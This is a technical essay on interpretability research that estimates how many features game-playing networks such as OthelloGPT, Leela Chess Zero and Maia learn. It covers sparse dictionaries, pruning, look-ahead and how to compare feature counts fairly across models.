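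Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares. A move is legal if the new disc and another of the player's discs enclose an unbroken line of opposing discs in a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then change colour. OthelloGPT therefore has to determine from the moves so far what is on each square, and find the empty squares from which the player can enclose a line.

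### Counting the legal-move rule

Suppose C4 is empty, the opponent has discs on D4 and E4, and the player to move has one on F4. Playing C4 encloses two discs, so the move is legal.

A single feature, "this move encloses a line", could cover this case and every other. A line can contain one to six opposing discs, so there could instead be six features, one for each length, or 48 if each of the eight directions has its own six. The count is much higher if every feature is tied to particular squares, as Gobet and Simon believe chess players' chunks are.

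Enclosing n discs takes a line of n + 2 squares, which fits in 7 − n positions along a row of eight. The eight rows and eight columns, each with two directions, give 32(7 − n) patterns. Each of the four diagonal directions adds (7 − n)² more.

| Enclosed discs | Rows and columns | Diagonals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 144 | 336 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
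| 5 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 672 | 364 | 1,036 |

In 76 of these patterns, the new disc would go on one of the four centre squares, which are never empty, so 960 patterns remain. The same count for a 6×6 board gives 360 patterns, or 316 without those that place the new disc on a centre square.

As in Nim, the number of features depends partly on how many steps the system can take. A program can loop through the squares and directions, so it needs only one copy of the rule. A network that checks each pattern separately in a single step needs 960 features.

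One option in between is for a network to have a feature for each square and direction that tells whether a line the player can close starts on the next square. The feature is true if the next square holds an opponent's disc and either the square after it holds the player's own disc or the same feature is true of the next square. Only 336 of these features fit on the board, but a line of six discs takes six steps to compute because each step needs the result of the one before.

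### Counting the facts about the board

To apply the rule, OthelloGPT needs a representation of the board. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a disc belonging to the player to move, or hold an opponent's disc, which makes 192 facts (180 without the centre squares). Researchers can read these facts from the network's activations with about 99 percent accuracy using linear probes, simple classifiers that give each fact its own direction.

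Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that describes the board with 67 lists of numbers instead of 192 directions. It learns one list for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the three states, and it scores "D4 is mine" by combining the list for D4 with the list for "mine". It matched the linear probes' 99 percent accuracy with 52 numbers per square and two per state. Another version replaced the square lists with one list for each of the eight rows and eight columns, for a total of 19 lists.

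Some of this structure seems to come from the network. About 60 percent of the squares with the most similar lists were neighbours on the board, far more than when Lee and colleagues gave their probe random codes for the same positions. Their result shows that 192 separate directions can have a shorter description, but they don't claim that OthelloGPT itself combines squares and states this way.

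A network that learns two games can also reuse board features across them. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello together with a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. The directions representing the board in the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. When the researchers changed the network's representation of one game's board, the other game's directions worked almost as well as the game's own. Adding a second set of rules therefore didn't double the number of board features.

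In another experiment, the second game had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The similarity between the two games' directions was 0.03, no higher than chance. After a single rotation of each layer's directions, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same treatment. The network had learned the same facts twice, in two nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so counting directions gives about twice as many features as counting facts.

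A network may also need less than the full board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took a network trained on one million games and trained it further to predict the board. The network often predicted a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. This makes sense for a network originally trained only to predict legal moves, since a disc's colour is irrelevant to that task if changing it wouldn't affect which moves are legal. The result is consistent with the accurate probes, because a network can contain information that it doesn't readily use when it learns a new task.

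### Why SAEs missed most of the board

In 2024 a researcher trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on an Othello network and found matches for only nine of the 180 board facts. A latent counted as a match for a fact if, at least 90 percent of the time, it was more active in a random position where the fact was true than in a random position where it was false.

All nine were about empty squares. These are the easiest facts to compute, because a square is empty until someone plays there, whereas a disc's colour can change many times. The total later rose to 33 after changes to the SAE and a switch to an earlier layer. The network was also fairly weak, since its first choice was an illegal move 5 percent of the time, but another group found much the same with the original OthelloGPT.

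One reply was that researchers don't choose a network's concepts. The 180 facts are natural to a person looking at a board, but the network may divide positions differently. For example, one latent was active when F2 through F6 were all white. The researcher answered that the individual facts clearly exist in the network, since probes can read them, so a method that misses them could also miss important concepts in other models.

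The sparsity penalty favours combined latents, which could reconcile these views. If runs of same-coloured discs are common, an SAE may learn one latent for a whole run even when the network represents the squares separately.

Results from Karvonen and colleagues fit this explanation. For each of 128 facts (a black or white disc on each square), they found the single latent with the highest F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent is active in every position where the fact is true and in no others. The average score was only 0.52.

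For each fact, they then collected every latent that was right at least 95 percent of the time when active, and counted the fact as true if any of them was active. This rebuilt the board with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.99 for linear probes. A latent for five white discs in a row helps in this test because it identifies five facts correctly whenever it is active. It does badly in the first test because F2 can be white when the other four squares aren't all white. The SAEs had therefore captured most of the board, but as combinations of facts.

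Doubling the dictionary's width improved both scores but barely changed the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. Those measures alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer the larger dictionary.

### A bag of heuristics

OthelloGPT could represent the rule for legal moves as a compact procedure or as hundreds of separate patterns. Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 guessed that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent of the player who moves next. This is often right, but other neurons have to correct it when it is wrong.

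The researchers found 610 neurons that identified legal-move patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Each neuron covered one or more patterns that make the same move legal. Neurons in three of the eight layers matched 75.2 percent of the 1,036 patterns at that threshold, and 90.6 percent when it was lowered to 0.9. Since only 960 of the patterns can occur, the network would have a good detector for nearly all of them at the lower threshold. The number of features it learned is therefore much closer to the number of patterns than to one for the single rule.

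In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

The other neurons may also follow rules. A pattern that encloses three or more discs involves at least five facts (an empty square, three opposing discs and the player's own disc), and 440 of the 1,036 patterns are that long. A tree with four questions can't check all the facts in such a pattern. Long lines are less common in play, though, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

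Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons. For each square, they switched off the neurons that their trees linked to one line pattern. Outside the central 4×4 area, the probability of a move that was legal because of that pattern fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of cases. When a different line made the same move legal, this happened in only 8 percent of cases. The neurons therefore contribute to recognising their patterns, but the network must also have other ways to recognise them, because the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases.

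### Whether a shorter method would fit

A commenter on the 2024 study doubted that a transformer could use the much shorter method a person uses, which is to update the board after every move. A transformer processes each move through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed about previous moves. If the network finishes working out the board in layer 5, layers 1 to 5 can't use the result when they process the next move. They have to start from a partly computed board, which favours rules that are usually right.

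The commenter also doubted that a general rule for all squares would need fewer neurons than separate patterns, because the network would still have to apply the rule to every square within the same few layers. This argument depends on the architecture. A chess network like Leela's, which has an activation vector for each square, can apply the same weights to every square.

Evidence from small networks supports the idea that networks use shortcuts. Singh and colleagues cite work by Dean Hazineh and colleagues, who found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which is too shallow to update the board move by move.

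*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) also gives evidence for more general mechanisms in attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier moves. Many attention heads seem to copy each disc's colour from previous moves, with extra weight on moves that flipped the disc. A rough model of this process correctly predicted the colours after attention 82 percent of the time. One mechanism may therefore help track colours across the whole board, which would otherwise require many local rules.

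Maar then tested whether individual neurons decide which discs a move flips. Each proposed rule covered a line with a given direction, length and end square, so the rules were the legal-move patterns seen from the other end of the line. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the rest to their average activity. If those neurons decided the flips, the network should still have flipped the right discs, but in most layers it did no better than when every neuron was set to its average. It did better only in later layers, where many neurons were kept.

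Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag of heuristics and warns that the code may have contained a bug. The test also covered only one family of rules. If the network usually combines several imperfect rules, keeping only the neurons that match one exact rule would remove much of what it relies on, so the result is also consistent with a messier bag of heuristics.

Different networks seem to learn similar features. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2 and Mistral. With enough random games, every model's first choice was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. A linear map could closely align the activations of different models, which suggests that the features aren't specific to one architecture. However, Yuan and Søgaard compared only final layers, where models that predict the same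 moves might have similar activations even if they compute those moves differently.

OthelloGPT's mistakes are easier to explain if the rules it learned are approximate. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability it gives to illegal moves grew as games went on, reaching 7.1 percent by move 58. A network that applied the rule for legal moves exactly would give illegal moves almost no probability at any stage.

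The training games also affect what a network learns. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. It could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. Such a network may have features for how a position arose, which the rules don't require.

### Pruning a network for a smaller board

The most detailed count for Othello comes from a 6×6 board. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on about 5.7 million random games. When a position had k legal moves, an average of 99.62 percent of the network's top k choices were legal.

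Zhang then trained a transcoder with 8,192 latents for each layer. The table shows how many were live and how many were active at once. "Explained by a rule" is the share of the latents Zhang analysed that a decision tree predicted with an F1 score above 0.99. The last column gives the number left after Zhang removed as many of the least active latents as possible while keeping accuracy at about 99.5 percent.

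| Layer | Live latents | Active at once | Explained by a rule | Left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 543 | 13.6 | 58.1% | 291 |
| 1 | 820 | 10.3 | 16.7% | 205 |
| 2 | 1,075 | 16.8 | 10.4% | 743 |
| 3 | 1,422 | 19.2 | 4.9% | 301 |
| 4 | 896 | 29.9 | 4.1% | 265 |
| 5 | 3,151 | 227.9 | 1.8% | 800 |

No transcoder came close to using its full width, so these counts aren't just the number of latents Zhang provided. Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty made almost no difference, but other training choices did. With momentum, a common optimiser setting, too many latents died and accuracy fell to about 98.4 percent. Zhang used only one width, so the experiment can't show whether a larger dictionary would have had more live latents.

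Pruning gives a better estimate of the required count, because it removes latents that the network can do without. In layer 1, three quarters of the live latents were unnecessary at this standard. The six pruned counts total 2,605, but that isn't the minimum for the whole network, because Zhang pruned each layer separately. If all six layers were pruned at once, small losses in accuracy could accumulate, and the network would then need more latents.

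The true minimum could also be much lower. Zhang removed latents in order of activity, so keeping one rare latent that the network needs would mean keeping every more active one, including useless ones. One latent in layer 2, which responded when all four corners and three edges were full, had 29 duplicates, so repetition could partly explain that layer's high pruned count.

These minimums are loose, as a comparison with the original network shows. The pruned transcoders for layers 2 and 5 have 743 and 800 latents, while the block that each one replaces has only 512 neurons, although each neuron may take part in several features. This dictionary needed 800 latents for layer 5 when Zhang pruned it in this way, and a different dictionary might need far fewer.

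Zhang's experiments also show that one fact can involve many latents. To make the network ignore an opposing disc on one square, Zhang switched off nine latents in layer 4. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02 to 7.37 percent. Switching off an unrelated latent had no such effect.

In the 8×8 network, Singh and colleagues erased the directions their probes used for each square and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes did no better than chance, so that layer seemed to have only one linear representation of each square. If the same is true of Zhang's network, the nine latents may come from feature splitting rather than from the network storing the fact nine times.

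### Features without a simple rule

In the first layer, most of the latents that Zhang analysed have a simple meaning, such as "nobody has played on square 27 yet". The share of latents that a rule explains almost perfectly falls from 58.1 percent in the first layer to 1.8 percent in the last. So even when a game is small and closed, most of the features a network learns may not be easy to describe.

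The size of the fall depends on the cut-off. At 0.90 instead of 0.99, trees explained 85 percent of the analysed latents in the first layer, 49 percent in layer 3 and 71 percent in the last layer. Many latents in the last layer follow a rule approximately, but Zhang notes that the trees are often too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

The trees could use about 700 board properties that Zhang had written by hand. For 13 percent of transcoder latents, neither a single tree nor a collection of 100 trees reached 0.90. Better properties might explain some of these latents. Few of the well-explained latents in the last layer seem to matter much, since only two of the 53 that passed the stricter test were among the 800 left after pruning.

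The 800 latents in the last layer are about two and a half times the 316 patterns that can make a move legal on this board. The pruned total for all layers is about eight times the number of patterns, although it also covers reconstructing the board. Repeating the experiment on an 8×8 board would help show what determines the count. The larger board has about three times as many legal-move patterns and 1.8 times as many board facts, but the rule is the same. If the pruned count stayed roughly constant, the network would probably be using something close to the general rule. If it tripled, the network would more likely be learning the patterns one by one.

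## Chess: how many features appear when play is strong

Chess networks are a better test of how many features good play requires than OthelloGPT, which only has to find legal moves. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess through self-play, as AlphaZero did. It normally combines a network with a search, but the network also plays well alone. Lin and colleagues studied a version called BT4. Without searching, it solved 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 percent of mate-in-five puzzles, and it won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

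### Half a million latents

Lin and colleagues trained two dictionaries for each of BT4's 15 layers. Each dictionary has 16,384 latents, for a total of 491,520. BT4 represents each square with 1,024 numbers, and they chose to give each dictionary 16 times as many latents. A factor of 8 would have halved the total.

Each layer has two dictionaries. One is a transcoder for the block that processes every square separately, and the other describes attention, which moves information between squares. Each latent in the attention dictionary reads one number from every square, adds them with weights that depend on the position, and writes the result along a single direction. For example, a latent can carry the information that a bishop is on d3 to the squares the bishop controls.

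Each dictionary can use 30 latents per square, so one position produces up to 57,600 activations (30 latents on 64 squares in 30 dictionaries). The number of different latents is smaller, because one latent can be active on many squares. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the 491,520 latents are live.

The interpretations were checked by writing rules for 21 latents and comparing each rule with the latent's activity. The table gives some of the results. Precision is how often the rule held when the latent was active, and recall is how often the latent was active when the rule held.

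| Rule | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square the player's knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Queen that the players can exchange | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

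So BT4 has derived features, including some for tactics, but we can't tell from 21 hand-picked latents how many of the others are tactical. Ratings by three chess players, on a scale from 1 to 5, are a little more informative. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. For complexity, transcoder latents averaged only 2.25 and attention latents 2.54. If the players saw a fair sample, a typical latent in this very strong network is fairly simple.

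### What low recall does to the count

The latent for mating threats was active in only a tenth of the cases that fit its rule, which Lin and colleagues suspect is due to feature splitting or absorption. If similar latents cover the remaining cases without overlapping, BT4 has about ten latents for the single feature defined by the rule.

The last layer has a more extreme example. BT4 scores a move from the squares where it starts and ends. One latent marks the preferred move's ending square with 78.7 percent recall, while another marks its starting square with only 1.7 percent recall. At 1.7 percent per latent, covering every case would take about 59 latents. The two facts are equally simple, but counting latents could give the starting square dozens of times as much weight as the ending square.

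Low recall has other possible causes. In these tests, a latent counted as active only above a tenth of its maximum strength, which excluded weaker responses. A latent might also represent something narrower than its rule, such as mating threats against a king in the corner. Such latents would be real features of the network, and merging them would make the count too low.

The dictionaries probably miss some features as well. They explained more than 60 percent of the variation in every layer, but the attention dictionaries did noticeably worse in the middle layers. The unexplained variation could contain features that no latent represents. Lin and colleagues don't report how well BT4 plays when the dictionaries replace its layers, so it's hard to tell how much the unexplained variation matters.

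### A missed mate in one

In one position, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, protected by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent, lower than the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture on g7.

Three attention latents, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carried information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square. Their directions had cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, so they represented almost the same fact. BT4's output depended on this fact, because pushing its activations strongly against these directions reduced the probability of the mate to 0.7 percent.

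The mistake came from White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the mate to 91.7 percent. Leaving it there but switching off the latent that marked it had nearly the same effect (90.6 percent). Lin and colleagues think the pawn made White's position look secure, which led BT4 to play cautiously. BT4 chose another move even though the relevant derived feature, a latent for attacking the king with the queen on h7, was already active.

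This is a single position, and BT4 rarely misses a mate in one. But Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles with a similar problem in another Leela network. They read off the network's top move after each layer by skipping the later layers. In these puzzles, the top move was correct at a middle layer but wrong at the final output. The network usually replaced a sacrifice or other forcing move with a quieter one. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed its activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. So a network can have the features it needs and still play worse because of how it weighs them.

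BT4 also seems to use different latents for different moves. Lin and colleagues took its two preferred moves in a position and found the 100 latents that most influenced each move's probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 latents (7.05 percent, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either). When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the sets shared about three (1.63 percent).

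Overlap would be low if strong play draws on many specialised features. It could also be low because of how the features were counted. If the comparison treated the same latent on two squares as two features, moves in different parts of the board would share few features even if they depended on the same few ideas.

### Lists of chess concepts

Starting with chess concepts and looking for them in a network avoids the choice of dictionary width. Karvonen and colleagues used a list of roughly 1,000 board properties, most of them piece placements. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used 172 concepts to study Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players. Their list includes forks, pins and exposed kings, but 128 entries are for a piece under threat on a particular square, and 16 are for captures on particular squares. Ignoring the squares would reduce the list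 to 32 concepts.

Jiao and colleagues also trained SAEs on Maia-2. They tried widths from one to 16 times the layer's 1,024 dimensions and kept the dictionaries that best matched a separate list of 93 labelled concepts. Those dictionaries had 16,384 latents, the largest width tried, so an even larger one might have scored better. Larger dictionaries also have an advantage in this test, because it scores each concept by its single best latent and more latents give more chances of a good match. Since there were 176 latents for every labelled concept, the result is little evidence of what most of the dictionary represents.

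*Chessformer* introduced Maia-3, a family of human-like networks, and trained a transcoder on two of the layers. The paper describes 38 of the first 40 latents, whose order is arbitrary, and 31 of them have a reasonably clear meaning. Some are very specific. One responds to an enemy bishop or knight on the edge of the board that is pinned to a rook, and another to a good square for a knight in positions from the Queen's Gambit, a common opening. The researchers picked these layers because they seemed the easiest to interpret, so latents in other layers may be less clear.

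Two of the 20 latents from one layer in the same sample appear to be duplicates, since both respond to squares that pawns of both sides control. Twenty latents form 190 pairs, so a sample of this size from a dictionary of several thousand would contain one matching pair on average only if each latent had dozens of near-copies. One pair could easily be luck, and the short descriptions may omit a difference between the two latents. Still, the pair suggests that there could be far fewer distinct ideas than latents.

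In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero for human chess concepts at different stages of training and in different layers. According to Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the concept of having both bishops was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it hadn't copied the idea. This is some of the best evidence that derived features appear as a network gets stronger, but it can't give the total number of features because such tests find only the concepts researchers look for.

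Strong networks also have concepts that are missing from lists of human chess concepts. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted some from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that illustrated those concepts. Nobody knows how much of what a superhuman network has learned such lists leave out.

### Look-ahead instead of stored patterns

A network could play strongly without a separate feature for every tactic if it worked out the consequences of moves internally. In one puzzle, White checks with a knight move to g6, Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White mates with a rook move to h4. Instead of storing a pattern for this kind of sacrifice, the network could combine a knight move, a pawn capture and a rook move, and use the same parts in thousands of other positions.

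Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that Leela looks ahead. They collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activations for one square with those from the altered position.

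If Leela looks ahead in the example above, the square h4 should matter even before the knight has moved, and it did. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the player's second move would end had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move ended, the largest effect of any other square was equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.

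Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Switching off this one connection, out of about 1.5 million attention values, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the square of the player's second move from Leela's activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent from the activations of a network with random weights.

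Other heads connect squares that a piece can move between. Of Leela's 360 attention heads, 22 do this for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A single knight head can cover all 336 knight moves on the board, whereas Stockfish's threat inputs list each one separately.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends this result. Cruz (2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. The mechanisms are similar at different distances into the future, so looking further ahead may not require a new set of features for each move. But Leela has different weights in each layer, so it has to learn a calculation several times to use it at several stages. That may be one reason BT4 has similar bishop latents in layers 1, 7 and 8.

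To look ahead, Leela still needs features for identifying moves worth considering and for evaluating the position at the end of a line. The evidence for look-ahead comes from unusually tactical positions. The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5 percent of the original collection, and most involve two moves to the same square, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they don't know exactly how it combines look-ahead with simpler rules.

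In Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, Leela's look-ahead worked normally, but the network still chose the wrong move. Look-ahead therefore seems to supplement Leela's other features rather than replace them. A count of latents could easily miss this mechanism because its power comes from a few parts that work in many combinations.

### Changing a network's strength without changing its weights

Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input and predicts that player's move. Changing the rating therefore makes the network play better or worse without changing its weights. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating and found the best move at higher ones.

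Simple classifiers identified the 172 chess concepts from Maia-2's activations with an average accuracy of about 96 percent, and each concept's accuracy typically varied by only 0.57 percentage points between ratings. When Maia-2 played like a beginner and failed to respond to a threat, its activations still encoded the threat.

This information could also be used to choose better moves. For positions that involved a given concept, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Strengthening the SAE latents most closely associated with each concept instead raised it to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for random latents. Most of the difference in strength therefore came from how the network used these features.

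Maia-2 was trained on games by players at all levels, so it needed the features strong players use, whatever rating it was given. A network trained only on beginners' games might never learn them. The 172 concepts are also fairly simple, and none involves a plan several moves long, so features that only strong players use could still weaken at low ratings without affecting the result.

Maia-3, which also takes ratings as input, provides some evidence of this. Litman switched off its attention heads one at a time, measured how much each affected the score of a move, and used the results to calculate the average layer on which the move depended. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and about 0.5 layers deeper for forks by other pieces, in a network with only eight layers.

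Two later heads explain much of the change for knights. Their effect grew by a factor of four to eight, until they accounted for 30 percent of the total. At least one of them seems to follow knight moves and identify squares from which a knight could make a fork. An earlier head, which the model used for all kinds of fork, had about the same effect at every rating. So when Maia-3 plays like a stronger player, it relies more on specialised calculations already in its weights.

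Some of the shift has nothing to do with good tactics, since blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. The shift for a knight fork was larger than the combined shift for a knight that only gives check and a knight that only attacks the queen. Litman suggests that the network may treat a fork as more than the sum of its two threats. If so, the fork should be counted as a separate feature, but testing that would require a dictionary of Maia-3's features.

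### Bigger networks and stronger play

Larger networks usually play better, which might seem to show that strength requires more features. The clearest measurements come from simpler games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style players of many sizes on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game about making lines of five. If two fully trained players have networks with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the first player's expected share of the points is

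1 / (1 + (N₂/N₁)^α)

The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. A player with twice its opponent's parameters should therefore score about 65 percent, a lead of 106 Elo. The pattern held until the players were close to perfect. After that, extra parameters made no difference, although a larger network could still have learned more features.

The numbers for chess are less regular. *Chessformer* compares three networks that Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search. Their ratings were 2044 with 9 million parameters, 2257 with 136 million, and 2299 with 270 million. The gain is roughly 50 Elo per doubling of parameters, with large margins of error.

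A network's design can matter more to its playing strength than its size. Two Leela networks in the same comparison had almost the same number of parameters. The one with 191 million, a transformer that treats squares as separate units and adapts its attention to the way pieces move, had a rating of 2374. The one with 195 million, an older type of network, had a rating of 2096. The stronger network's slightly lower parameter count is no reason to think it had fewer features.

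A parameter is a single number in the network's weights, and most parameters contribute to many features. Extra parameters may make existing features more accurate without adding new ones.

One could still estimate the number of features from the number of parameters by assuming that each skill takes up a fixed amount of the network. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed such a model for language models in 2023. In it, a network learns skills in order of how often they are useful, and a network with twice as many parameters learns twice as many skills. If this held exactly for game positions, a network's error would be low on common positions and jump sharply on positions too rare for it to have had the capacity to learn.

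In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found no such jump in Connect Four. The error rose smoothly from common positions to rare ones, probably because positions aren't independent skills. In checkers and in Oware, a game about capturing seeds, networks above a certain size played worse. They had become better at common positions near the end of the game, which mattered less, and worse at important early ones. These results therefore don't provide a way to convert a network's size into a number of skills.

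Maia-3 gives a more direct reason to think that strong play demands more from a network. *Chessformer* reports that increasing Maia-3 from 5 million to 79 million parameters improved its predictions of strong players' moves several times as much as its predictions of weak players' moves. Its explanation is that beginners' moves are simple but partly random, so a larger network has little more to learn about them, while strong players are more consistent but have reasons for their moves that are harder to learn. This fits the idea that strong play depends on many exceptions, although the extra parameters could equally have improved the network's look-ahead.

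### Comparing counts across strengths

None of these studies compares the number of features in networks of different strengths. Their dictionary sizes can't be used for this comparison because the differences come from the networks' dimensions and the researchers' settings.

| Network | What it learned to do | Dimensions | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues' chess network | Predict moves from game transcripts | 512 | 4,096 or 8,192 |
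| Maia-2 | Predict human moves, including blunders | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| BT4 | Play as well as possible | 1,024 | 16,384 |

BT4 is far stronger than the players Maia-2 imitates, but the dictionaries for the two models are the same size. Both groups of researchers made the dictionary 16 times as large as the number of dimensions in the layer, and the two layers have the same number of dimensions. The larger of Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries used the same factor, but they are half the size of the other two because the layer has half as many dimensions.

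The ratings that Sandmann and colleagues measured after each layer don't provide a comparison either. Their Leela network, with layers numbered 0 to 14, was rated 1117 when they skipped the layers after layer 11 and 2268 with every layer. The last three layers might add many features, or they might mainly turn existing ones into a form the output can use. To tell these apart, researchers would need to count live latents in each layer at the same reconstruction accuracy. Making the same measurement on copies of one network saved at different stages of training, like the ones McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero, would test directly whether the count rises with strength.

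## Whether narrow models can be shown to have fewer features

A narrow model could turn out to have fewer features than a general one even if neither has a definite number, as long as researchers measure both in the same way. Published dictionaries don't meet this condition.

The dictionaries for BT4, the Leela chess network, have 16,384 latents each. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for a family of open language models, and those for Qwen3.5-27B have 81,920 latents each, five times as many. This ratio does not by itself show that a general model has five times as many features as a chess network.

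| Network | Dimensions | Latents per dictionary | Latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT4 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, narrower release | 2,048 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wider release | 2,048 | 131,072 | 64 |

The factor of five is just the ratio of the layers' dimensions, because both groups chose 16 latents per dimension. The Qwen Team released dictionaries of two widths for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so if width measured the number of features, that one model would have both twice and eight times as many as BT4. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used the same four widths, from about 16,000 to about a million, for Google models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. By that measure, the smallest model would have as many features as one a hundred times its size.

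Counting only live latents doesn't help much. Both the Qwen Team and Lin and colleagues added a term to the training loss to prevent dead latents, and *Qwen-Scope* reports that almost none of its dictionaries had a significant number of them. The live count is therefore close to the width the researchers chose.

The same problem affects comparisons of what latents do. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), 9.75 percent of the latents for Llama-3.1-8B passed a test for a specialised role in attention, compared with 53.82 percent for a Gemma 2 model. The Llama dictionary was twice as wide, and the paper lists width and feature splitting as possible reasons for the gap. If the number of specialised latents stayed the same, doubling the width would halve Gemma's percentage to about 27 percent, so width alone can't explain the whole gap.

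### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison needs two networks with the same architecture, one trained on a single domain and the other on many. Researchers would train dictionaries on the same layer of each, with the same method, amount of data and number of active latents. At each of several dictionary widths, they would remove the least useful latents until the network kept only, say, 95 percent of its performance, then count the latents that remained.

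Keeping 95 percent of performance can mean different things for different networks, because researchers usually measure it against the increase in loss from setting the layer's activations to zero. If this raises the specialist's loss by 2 and the general model's by 10, keeping 95 percent allows an extra loss of 0.1 in the specialist and 0.5 in the general model. Researchers should report these absolute figures as well.

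The comparison also depends on the inputs. If researchers test each network on its own kind of data, the general model will probably have more features simply because its inputs are more varied. Testing both networks only on chess positions can show whether the specialist uses fewer features for chess, which matters more for understanding how a system plays.

Researchers would also need several copies of each network, trained from different random seeds. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes small networks trained on one, two or three of seven tasks about the same world. Copies trained on the same single task could differ considerably, while copies trained on the same two tasks had a similarity of at least 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. This suggests that a reliable feature count may require more copies for single-task networks, though the experiment didn't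 count features.

### A ranking that holds and one that reverses

The figures in this table are invented. They show how many latents each model might need to keep 95 percent of its performance.

| Dictionary width | General model | Specialist A | Specialist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3,100 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| 16,384 | 7,800 | 3,400 | 6,900 |
| 65,536 | 16,500 | 5,200 | 21,000 |

None of the counts levels off, so the table doesn't give a total for any model. Specialist A still needs fewer latents than the general model at every width, which would be good evidence that it has fewer features. This result wouldn't show how many fewer, because A's count falls from 61 percent of the general model's at the smallest width to 32 percent at the largest.

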